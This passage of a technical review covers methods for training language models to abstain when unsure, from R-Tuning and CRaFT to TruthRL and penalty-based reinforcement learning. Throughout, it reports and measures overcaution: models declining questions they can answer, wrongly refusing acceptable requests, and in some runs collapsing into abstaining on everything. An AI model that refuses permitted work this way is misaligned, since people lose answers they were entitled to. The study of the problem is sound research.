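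Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured more directly how often a model declines questions it can answer. They used repeated sampling to identify questions that the original model could answer reliably. Qwen-2.5-7B declined none of these questions before R-Tuning and 10.5% afterwards. When the researchers added only irrelevant documents to the prompt, the rate was 35.5% before training and 67.8% afterwards. Training seems to have made the model much more likely to abstain when something in the prompt looked unhelpful, even if it could answer the question.

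Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two problems with the labels. One is that similar questions can get opposite labels. A model may know the birthplace of one minor politician and not of another, while its internal representations of the two questions are almost identical. Training then pushes the model to answer one and decline the other, with little basis for telling them apart. To check this, they found the most similar "answer" question for each "I don't know" question. In every combination of model and dataset they tried, many of these pairs met a strict standard of similarity.

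The other problem is that fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer, while the labels stay the same. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, which they call rehearsal training, then tested it again on the full set. On MMLU, the copy of Llama 3 8B improved on 69% of the questions on which its correctness had been below 0.5. This figure includes even small improvements, because Zhu and colleagues measured correctness on multiple-choice questions as the probability of the right option and counted any increase. On TriviaQA, the share was between 12% and 23%, depending on how much rehearsal data they used.

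The R-Tuning results fit this second explanation. On ParaRel, the 13B model answered 44% of questions, close to the 42% that the original model got right. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, however, raised accuracy to 67%. The labels apparently limited the model to what it could do before training.

### Fewer conflicting labels

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, filters the training examples. It drops any "I don't know" question on which the model improved during rehearsal. It then ranks the remaining questions by certainty, meaning how closely the model's sampled answers agree, whether or not they are right. For multiple-choice questions, certainty depends on how strongly the model favours one option. CRaFT keeps the "answer" questions with the highest certainty and the "I don't know" questions with the lowest, which removes many of the similar pairs with opposite labels. The developer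 then fine-tunes the original model on the remaining examples.

The next table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with points per 100 questions calculated from the published rates. "Plain labels" means labelling by correctness alone. In the prompted version, the untrained model was told to say "I don't know" if it didn't know.

| Questions | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among answered questions | Points at t = 0.5 | Points at t = 0.75 |
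|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Original | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 67% | 33.7 | −32.5 |
| MMLU | Prompted | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 75% | 33.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | Plain labels | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 75% | 42.3 | −0.9 |
| MMLU | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 85% | 43.7 | 24.5 |
| TriviaQA | Original | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 67% | 33.6 | −32.8 |
| TriviaQA | Prompted | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 72% | 33.1 | −8.5 |
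| TriviaQA | Plain labels | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 77% | 32.2 | 5.8 |
| TriviaQA | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 80% | 32.6 | 10.8 |

CRaFT made the model more selective, but it's odd to call this a cure for over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues tested two models on four sets of questions, and in seven of the eight cases CRaFT produced more abstentions and fewer correct answers than plain labels did. The benefit came from a larger fall in wrong answers. On TriviaQA at t = 0.5, neither method improved the score, since the original model scored highest by answering everything.

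Some of the lost correct answers result from fine-tuning itself rather than from the abstention labels. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ordinary TriviaQA answers, its share of correct answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0%.

Zhu and colleagues judge the methods by a single score of their own: the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers multiplied by a penalty. The penalty equals the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. By the formula above, this sets t to the original model's forced accuracy, which for Llama 3 8B is about 67% on MMLU and 40% on Natural Questions. The score therefore also has a hidden threshold, which varies by dataset.

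Sorting by certainty has another drawback. A question that the model gets wrong in the same way every time has high certainty, so it is among the first that CRaFT drops from the "I don't know" examples. Users are least likely to catch these confident mistakes.

### Adjusting refusals after training

With any of these methods, a developer who wants a different threshold has to rebuild the dataset and train another model. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by starting every training reply with one of two special markers, one for refusals and the other for ordinary responses. The trained model assigns a probability to the refusal marker before it writes anything else. A developer can choose a cutoff and have the software insert the refusal marker whenever its probability is above that cutoff. Lowering the cutoff produces more refusals without further training.

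This cutoff could work like a stated threshold if the labels came from single sampled answers, as in the ideal version of R-Tuning. The refusal marker's probability would then approach 1 − q, so setting c = 1 − t would give the answering rule. At t = 0.75, for example, the model would refuse whenever the marker's probability was above 0.25.

Labels based on ten samples and a cutoff don't allow this conversion. Suppose the model accurately estimates that q is 0.6 on some question. The probability of the refusal marker should then be near 1 if the labels used a cutoff of 0.75, and near 0 if they used 0.5. The developer can't tell from either probability whether the model should answer at t = 0.65.

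Jain and colleagues took most of their refusals from a dataset of requests that a chatbot should decline because they are unsafe, incomplete or impossible for it to carry out. They didn't train on questions that the model got wrong, so the marker's probability reflects whether a request belongs to one of these types, rather than the chance of a correct answer. It isn't very accurate even as a forecast of refusal, since predicted and actual refusal rates differed by an average of 27 percentage points, or 23 after a standard correction.

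The adjustment increases correct refusals, but it also increases wrongful ones. The test contained 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. With c = 0.1, Llama 3 8B refused 95% of the incomplete requests, up from 91% with no cutoff, but wrongly refused 23% of the acceptable ones, up from 13%. Using a separate marker for each type of refusal gave finer control. When Jain and colleagues applied the lower cutoff to only two of the five types, refusals in those two rose from about 85% to between 90% and 94%, while wrongful refusals hardly changed.

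Training a model to refuse questions on one subject can make it refuse questions on others. Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline 2,000 questions about events that happened after its training data ended or whose dates were unclear. The model then refused about 15% of TriviaQA questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events to the training set prevented this.

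Dates probably avoid the over-refusal found with similar questions that have opposite labels, because a date gives the model a cue for when to decline. The model can learn to decline questions about events after a certain year, but the wording of a question about a minor politician rarely shows whether the model can answer it correctly.

### Cutting an answer short

A long answer may be partly right, so replacing all of it with "I don't know" would discard correct information. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) trained models to give only the parts they were likely to get right. They had the untuned model write an answer, then split it into single facts or reasoning steps. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checked each part against a reference. They deleted the false facts from biographies, where each fact is independent of the others. In mathematics,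 medicine and code, later steps depend on earlier ones, so they cut the answer at the first error and added "Unsure from here".

Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the model's caution by choosing which answer to cut. They sampled five answers to each prompt, sorted them from least to most accurate, and picked one by its rank, α. A low α selects one of the worse answers, which leaves less text after the cut and trains a more cautious model. In their example, a triangle and a rectangle share a base of 8 and a height of 5, and the task is to find what fraction of the rectangle the triangle covers. At α = 0.4, the training reply gives only the triangle's area. At 0.6 it also gives the rectangle's area, and at 0.8 it includes the final answer, one half.

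For a reply with just one fact, the rank can be converted into a probability of being right. With five samples, α = 0.4 picks the second-worst, which is correct only if at least four of the five are, so the implied cutoff is 80%. By the same reasoning, α = 0.6 implies a cutoff of 60% and α = 0.8 a cutoff of 40%. The rank can't be converted this way for longer replies, because it applies to the whole reply while the cut applies to its parts.

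Franzmeyer and colleagues' most cautious version of Llama 3 70B, trained on all four subjects together, raised the share of correct parts from 51% to 87%. Its replies contained an average of 25% of the parts needed for a full answer. The abstract gives this completeness as 53% of what ordinary fine-tuning achieves, which would put ordinary fine-tuning at about 47%. At these rates, for every 100 parts needed, the cautious model would give about 25 correct parts and 4 wrong ones, compared with 47 correct and 45 wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. This rough calculation suggests that the cautious training removed about nine in ten false statements and about half of the correct ones.

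Partial answers also did better than a rival method that either answered in full or abstained. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared the two using the F1 score, which combines correctness and completeness. For the 70B model, partial answers scored 0.68 on mathematics and 0.41 on code, while the rival method scored 0.53 and 0.19. The benefit over ordinary fine-tuning is less clear, because partial answers had the same F1 score on mathematics and a slightly lower one on code (0.41 against 0.44).

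In another version, the model gives the whole answer but marks the parts it is unsure of. If readers ignore the marked parts, correctness improves about as much as when the model omits them, and readers who want a complete draft still get one. This may well be more useful for code, since a programmer can check a doubtful line more easily than write a missing one. Both versions need a separate model for each setting of α, as Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge.

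### What a threshold in the prompt would require

R-Tuning, CRaFT, refusal tokens and HALT all leave the threshold out of the prompt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) includes it, instructing the model to answer only if the probability of being correct is greater than a given number and otherwise to return "IDK". The prompt also includes two worked examples. A question about the capital of France is answered, and a question about which whole number an unnamed person privately chose yesterday gets "IDK". These examples don't change with the threshold, and both replies are correct at ordinary thresholds, so they show the model that it may abstain but not that its decision should depend on the stated threshold.

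To teach that, a dataset has to include the same question at several thresholds, with the reply changing once t exceeds q. The question with 6 correct answers in 10 would appear with its answer at t = 0.5 and with "I don't know" at t = 0.75. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong are much less useful, because their labels are the same at nearly every threshold. If most of the data consisted of such questions, the model could do well in training while ignoring the threshold. A filter like CRaFT's could worsen this problem, since it tends to favour the clearest cases.

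High thresholds would also need many more samples. With ten answers per question, a success rate above 90%, 95% or 99% requires all ten to be correct. The three thresholds would therefore produce identical labels, and the model would not learn to treat them differently. Even at 75%, estimating q to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 300 samples per question.

Sampling only one answer per question would take less compute. Each "I don't know" example would then get a weight equal to the error penalty for the threshold in its prompt. Individual labels would be unreliable, but across many similar questions the model should learn to answer when q is above t.

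Either way, the developer would have to keep the labels up to date. Fine-tuning can move q across the threshold, so the model may need to answer a question by the end of training that was correctly labelled "I don't know" at the start. Resampling between rounds of training would help. Reinforcement learning already does this because it scores replies from the current model, but it can also lead to excessive abstention.

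## Reinforcement learning with one fixed penalty for wrong answers

With reinforcement learning, the developer sets the confidence threshold by choosing the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. The model then learns from its own attempts which questions are worth answering, so the developer doesn't have to decide beforehand which ones deserve an "I don't know".

### Three rewards, one threshold

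Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention r and a wrong answer −λ. Answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, so it pays when

q − λ(1 − q) > r, which means q > (λ + r)/(1 + λ).

When r = 0, the threshold is t = λ/(1 + λ), and when λ = 1, it is t = (1 + r)/2.

A developer can therefore raise the threshold by penalizing errors more heavily or giving more credit for abstaining, and the two are interchangeable. If r is less than 1, subtracting r from all three rewards and then dividing them by 1 − r doesn't change which choice is better. The rewards become 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −(λ + r)/(1 − r) for a wrong answer. (If r is 1 or more, the model should never answer.) A threshold of 75%, for example, results from a penalty of 3 with no credit for abstaining, a penalty of 1 with a credit of 0.5, or no penalty with a credit of 0.75. Kalai and colleagues use the last combination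 in their journal article.

The three versions result in the same training under GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each reply gets the same advantage whichever version the developer picks.

### TruthRL and a threshold of one half

The simplest choice of rewards is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used these rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO. The training data came from CRAG, a set of factual questions for testing models that look things up. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one document) and MuSiQue (harder questions with several steps). They ran every test with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

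The table shows the Llama model's averages over the four sets, and the last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The "right-or-wrong" model was trained the same way, except that abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer.

| Documents | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
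| No | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| No | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Yes | Prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Yes | R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 45% |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

Without documents, R-Tuning and TruthRL abstained about equally often, but TruthRL's answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 37% for R-Tuning's. TruthRL's gain came from better choices about which questions to answer. With documents, TruthRL also answered more questions correctly than the untrained model. On CRAG alone, its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% of questions and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

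The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers in both halves of the table, but it eliminated abstention, as expected from how that reward is calculated. Which model is better depends on how harmful a mistake is. With documents, TruthRL gives about 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

Wei and colleagues explain the result by saying that training encourages abstaining when a group of sampled replies contains only wrong answers and abstentions, and discourages it when the group contains at least one correct answer. The second claim isn't quite right. With these rewards, training discourages abstaining only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones, so a group with one correct and five wrong answers still encourages it.

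Wei and colleagues also tried labeling the training questions that were beyond the model's knowledge. They sampled 256 answers to each question, applied the label if none of the answers was correct, and gave +1 for abstaining on the labeled questions. Average points per hundred questions at t = 0.5 fell from 25.6 to 23.2. The researchers attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model learned during training. Outdated labels were also one of the causes of over-refusal in supervised fine-tuning.

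### Varying the credit for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also kept the penalty at 1 while varying the credit for abstaining, and concluded that zero credit works best. They judged the models by right answers minus wrong answers, which is the score for t = 0.5. This favored the zero-credit model, which was trained for that threshold. Scoring the same three models at other thresholds changes the ranking. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with documents, in points per hundred questions calculated from the published rates.

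| Credit for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points at t = 0.25 | Points at t = 0.5 | Points at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 50.1 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 45.2 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

At t = 0.75, the model with a credit of 0.5 scores best and is the only one of the three that beats abstaining on every question. At t = 0.25, the model trained for 50% scores slightly higher than the one trained for 25%, but the gap is small enough to be chance. Still, the models' behaviour differs only modestly. Raising the implied threshold from 50% to 75% increased accuracy on answered questions only from 74% to 76%.

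Smaller models can react far more sharply. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewards, again with a penalty of 1 for mistakes, on Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. The questions were multiple-choice medical entrance exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset, with "I Don't Know" added as a fifth option.

| Credit for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
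|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% |

Both models abstained more often as the credit for abstaining rose, but Granite went from answering every question to answering none over a range where Qwen still answered most of them. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but Granite's change is much too large for that.

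On MATH, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers, the Granite model trained with reinforcement learning alone never abstained in testing. Before training, it replied "I don't know" to 0.03% of problems. The algorithm samples eight replies per problem, so at that rate only about one problem in 400 would produce any abstention to reward. Jha and colleagues call this insufficient exploration.

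They then added supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so that the model would abstain often enough for the reward to have an effect. In one version they replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know", which teaches a model that it may abstain but not when. After reinforcement learning with a credit of −0.5, that model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. The model without the fine-tuning had got 66% right and 34% wrong. The fine-tuned model was less accurate even on the problems it chose to answer (57% against 66%).

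The other version took its "I don't know" labels from the model's own mistakes, as in R-Tuning. On MATH, the model abstained more often as the credit for abstaining rose, from 5% of problems at −0.95 to 44% at −0.5 and 96% at 0.

### Reinforced Hesitation on logic puzzles

Varying the penalty itself opens up much higher thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues, whose prompts with stated penalties had so little effect on leading models, call their training method Reinforced Hesitation. It follows the usual RLVR cycle, but adds an instruction to the prompt and replaces the right-or-wrong reward with a three-way one:

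1. Each training prompt includes an instruction that permits "I don't know".
2. The model writes its replies, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
3. The program gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. A reply it can't read, because of a missing tag or because it ran past the length limit, gets a further penalty of 0.5λ.
4. An RL algorithm updates the model with these rewards, and the cycle starts again.

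The main experiment used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads statements by five, six or seven inhabitants and must work out who is which. A third of the puzzles were hard, with nested conditions in the statements. The researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 puzzles at penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, which imply confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 67%, 83%, 91% and 95%. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

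The model trained without a penalty answered nearly every puzzle and got about 84% right. With penalties of 1 and 2, the models abstained on between 15% and 30% of puzzles and were right on 95% and 97% of the puzzles they answered. With a penalty of 10, accuracy on answered puzzles exceeded 99%. The model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on 60% of the hard puzzles and only 10% of the easy ones. Mohamadi and colleagues report that models trained with a penalty of 1 or more answered fewer than 2% of puzzles wrongly, but 95% accuracy on about 80% of the puzzles implies closer to 4% for the model with a penalty of 1.

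At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was learning when to abstain and hadn't lost the ability to solve puzzles. The recovery supports their interpretation, but the model could easily have failed to recover. Each training step sampled 2,048 replies, about two thirds of them to easy puzzles, so at the peak only some 40 replies per step attempted an easy puzzle and gave the model a chance to learn that answering was worthwhile.

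According to the main text, the model trained at λ = 20 didn't recover and abstained on everything, though a figure caption in the appendix describes it only as answering less often. Abstaining on everything earns zero. When the researchers tested the λ = 10 model at a penalty of 20, it earned 0.559 points per puzzle. The λ = 20 model could have done at least as well by behaving the same way, so its abstaining on everything was a failure of training rather than a rational response to the penalty.

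That figure comes from a cross-evaluation, in which Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model at every penalty. With no penalty for errors, the model trained at λ = 0 scored best, with 0.837 points per puzzle. At a penalty of 20, the same model lost 2.36 points per puzzle. The best model for each penalty was usually the one trained at that penalty or a neighbouring one, and no model was best at every penalty. On MATH, where the researchers trained the larger Qwen3.5 4B at five penalties, the model trained at the penalty being tested scored best for three of the five. They attribute the puzzle results in which a different model scored best to randomness and imperfect training.

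### Asking several models in turn

A developer who has trained such a series can also combine the models in a cascade. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle to the λ = 10 model first. If it abstained, the puzzle passed to the λ = 5 model, then to those trained at 2, 1 and 0, until one answered. This cascade got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, using an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. Stopping the cascade earlier makes the system more cautious. On MATH, the full cascade got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, while the cascade without its last model got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 4.6%.

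Asking one model repeatedly has a similar effect, because its replies vary. Retrying until it answers in effect lowers its threshold. The λ = 1 puzzle model got 77.5% right on a single attempt and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers let it try up to 64 times and took its first answer, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%, so wrong answers must have risen from about 3% to 7%. Retrying therefore gains about 11 points per hundred puzzles at a penalty of 1, but loses 25 at a penalty of 10.

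### How training collapses into abstention

Granite at a credit of 0.3 and the puzzle model at λ = 20 both ended up abstaining on everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of how this happens.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question, and let m = q − λ(1 − q) be the average score of an answer. The expected reward is then pm. Training changes p indirectly, through an internal score v, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A small change in v changes the expected reward at the rate

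p(1 − p)m.

The gradient has the right sign, since it raises p on questions worth answering and lowers it on the others. But its factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. The factor is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001, which makes the gradient about 90 times weaker.

This would do little harm if the model had a separate v for every question, and Che and colleagues prove that such a model doesn't collapse. But real models use largely the same parameters for all questions. Suppose λ = 3, with q = 0.9 on half the questions and q = 0.2 on the other half. An answer is worth 0.6 points on average in the first half and −2.2 in the second, for an overall average of −0.8. Until the model learns to distinguish the halves, it can raise its reward fastest by answering less often on all questions. By the time it could distinguish them, it may be answering so few questions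 that it is rarely rewarded for a correct answer. The problem is hard to see in the training curve, because the average reward rises steadily from a negative number to zero.

Developers often add a term that penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour, known as a KL penalty, and might expect it to prevent this. Che and colleagues show that its pull on v contains the same factor p(1 − p). It fades just when the developer needs it. (The puzzle models had no KL penalty at all.)

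In theory, a model collapses into abstention only if answering every question would lose points on average, which happens when its forced accuracy is below the threshold. Granite's results on MedMCQA fit this well. Its accuracy without the abstention option was 47%, and it kept answering at thresholds of 25% and 37.5%, abstained on 78% of questions at 50%, and abstained on all of them at 65%. Qwen3's accuracy was 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and it never collapsed. On the puzzles, the thresholds at λ = 10 and λ = 20 were both above the 84% accuracy of the model trained without a penalty. The formatting rule may have further encouraged abstention there, because a short "I don't know" avoids the risk of running past the length limit. At first, a quarter of replies to easy puzzles and 90% of replies to hard ones ran past it, and at λ = 20 each unreadable reply lost at least 10 points.

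Low accuracy is a condition for collapse but doesn't guarantee it. Even after being trained to answer every question, Qwen2.5 7B got only 35% of CRAG questions right without documents, well below TruthRL's threshold of 50%. After TruthRL training, it still answered about a third of the questions, with 74% accuracy. The theory also describes a simplified model that decides whether to answer using one internal score, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that their most general theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models. Their experiments do show collapse in real models. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model started answering again much later, as the theory allows.

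Ordinary GRPO adds a complication once answers are rare. Take a group of eight replies with seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The mean reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is

(−λ + λ/8)/(λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.6.

A single correct answer would get +2.6, so a mistake counts exactly as much as a success, whatever penalty λ the developer chose. Che and colleagues conclude that in this case GRPO trains towards a threshold of 50%. At λ = 4.5, where the threshold should be 82%, it would encourage answers to every question with q between 50% and 82%. Their remedy is to have the model always answer and report its confidence, and to apply the threshold afterwards.

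### Adjusting the reward question by question

Other researchers keep abstention as an action and try to fit its reward to each question. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from TruthRL's rewards and add 1 − 2h to the advantage of every abstention in a group, where h is the share of the group's attempted answers that are correct. This discourages abstaining when most attempts are correct and encourages it when most are wrong.

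In the group of eight with four correct answers, two wrong answers and two abstentions, h is two thirds, and TIAR changes the abstentions' advantage from −0.3 to about −0.63. The sign stays the same because GRPO's own advantage for abstentions already switches sign at h = 0.5. TIAR therefore increases the size of the advantage but leaves the threshold at 50%. It also can't correct a model that has collapsed into always abstaining, since a group with no attempts gets no adjustment.

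Pan and colleagues change the advantage instead of the reward because a higher reward for abstaining raises the group's mean on hard questions, which lowers the advantage of the rare correct answer. When they tried raising the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

The benefits are slight. The researchers measured F1 scores on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that call for abstention because, for instance, they rest on a false premise or omit necessary information. F1 combines the share of warranted abstentions that a model makes with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 AbstentionBench datasets, close to the half expected by chance. Each result comes from a single training run. Multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 gave worse results than either using it in full or leaving it out, which suggests that luck in training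 matters as much as the method. Many of these questions have no good answer, so abstaining on them is right at any ordinary threshold.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the rewards for both answers and abstentions. A correct answer starts at 1 and a wrong one at −1, and each loses half the squared gap between correctness (1 or 0) and the model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to the words it wrote. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.995 and a wrong one −1.405. An abstention earns b − 0.5, where b is the probability, estimated from the group, that the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

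Counting the evidence this way is more careful than using the raw share of correct attempts, because it also accounts for the number of attempts. With two correct attempts and six wrong ones, b is 0.91 and an abstention earns 0.41. With one correct and three wrong, the share is the same, but an abstention earns only 0.31. If every reply in the group abstains, all get zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

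Zhang and colleagues present the method partly as a way to discourage unnecessary abstention. They compared it with TruthRL on three sets of questions with retrieved documents. The average rates below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% | 21.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% | 21.8 |
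| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthRL | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.9% | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% | 20.9 |

CalibraRL abstained more than TruthRL on every set with both models. Llama gave up about as many correct answers as wrong ones, which barely changes its score at t = 0.5 but improves it at higher thresholds. Qwen gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than it did with TruthRL. Part of the extra caution probably comes from CalibraRL's confidence term. On a question with q = 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, an answer loses about 0.2 points on average under CalibraRL but breaks even under TruthRL, so CalibraRL's implied threshold is a little above 50%.

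The adaptive reward for abstaining didn't reduce abstention either. Llama abstained on 49.8% of questions with the adaptive reward and 46.2% with a constant reward of zero, while Qwen abstained on 40.8% and 39.4%. We can't tell from these totals how many abstentions were unnecessary, because the comparison doesn't include what the models would have answered. The researchers also trained Llama with the abstention reward's cutoff set to 25% and 75% instead of 50%. A higher cutoff made answers more accurate on Natural Questions but changed very little on TriviaQA.

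### A new threshold needs a new model

All these methods fix the threshold before training begins. A user who wants an 80% threshold needs a model trained with a penalty of 4, but the nearest puzzle models were trained for 67% and 83%. The 67% model would give some answers that the user wants withheld, and the 83% model would withhold some that the user wants. Changing the threshold in the prompt would not help, because the puzzle models' training prompts contained no such number. Even if those prompts had stated the penalty, it would have been the same throughout training.

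Training another model takes a lot of compute. Pan and colleagues needed about 107 GPU-hours for a short run on 656 questions with an 8-billion-parameter model. A cascade gives a few more operating points, but its operator has to keep every model in the series available, and its settings still don't correspond to thresholds a user could name. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate changed much less than it did across the separately trained models.

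## Why the first models trained on stated thresholds ignored them

A developer who wants one model to work at every threshold can vary the threshold during training. Each prompt states its own t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected reward only if q is above t, so a model that maximized its reward would follow the instruction at every threshold. Wu and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues each trained a model this way, and both models behaved much the same whatever threshold the prompt stated.

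### Explicit Risk Thresholding

Wu and colleagues called their version Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training example, they drew the threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and inserted it into the sentence that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, about 17,000 maths problems whose answers a program can check. They tested the model every ten steps, up to step 60, on AIME 2024, problems from an American mathematics competition. They also trained a baseline with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

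The model failed all four requirements set for it. Its rates of abstention and of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold t. At t = 0, where abstaining can never beat a guess, it still abstained, and it often got fewer problems right than the baseline. The ratio of right to wrong answers didn't rise with t. At t = 1, where the model should answer only when it is certain, it still made mistakes.

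Training made wrong answers rarer, but similarly at all thresholds, which is how a fixed-penalty model would behave.

Wu and colleagues blamed a "noisy optimization landscape", meaning that so many different thresholds kept the model from learning a consistent strategy. They described these experiments as preliminary, didn't test the explanation, and then trained models that report a confidence score.

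The way they drew t creates a more specific problem. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum T, the average penalty is

−1 − ln(1 − T)/T.

This average is about 1.6 for T = 0.9, 3.7 for T = 0.99 and 5.9 for T = 0.999. It grows without limit as T approaches 1, so the average penalty over the full range is infinite. A model that hasn't yet learned to use the threshold in the prompt faces that average, so unless it never makes mistakes, its best policy is never to answer. Actual training runs draw a finite number of thresholds, but the penalties are still very uneven. In a batch of 256 prompts, about half the penalties would be below 1 and the largest would usually be above 100.

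But this can't be the direct cause of the failure, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps the largest penalties from producing equally large updates. This division also does harm.

### One model for five penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues avoided extreme penalties by using only five values of λ: 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. They drew one at random for each training prompt and stated the penalty in the prompt, so the model had to work out the threshold. They used the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, and the same MATH problems as for their separate fixed-penalty models, so the results are directly comparable. The problems came from the two hardest levels, with 3,994 for training and 2,538 for validation. Here are the results for the separate models, averaged over 16 replies per problem.

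| Error penalty λ | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The abstention rate varied by 34 percentage points across the separate models. The single model abstained more each time the penalty in its prompt rose, but its rate varied by only 8 points, so it couldn't both answer nearly everything at a penalty of 0 and abstain on a third of the questions at a penalty of 10.

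Much of the 34-point range comes from one model, since the other four span just 13 points. But the λ = 10 model's extra caution was worthwhile. At a penalty of 10, it scored 0.39 points per problem, compared with 0.28 for the model trained at a penalty of 5.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained another model at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, which corresponds to a threshold of 78%. It did slightly better than the model that had the true penalty in its prompt.

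Their explanation starts from the reward. At a given penalty λ, the expected reward is

P(right) − λ · P(wrong),

where both probabilities may depend on the λ in the prompt. Suppose the model's replies don't depend on it. Then P(right) and P(wrong) are the same at every penalty, and averaging over the five values gives

P(right) − 3.6 · P(wrong).

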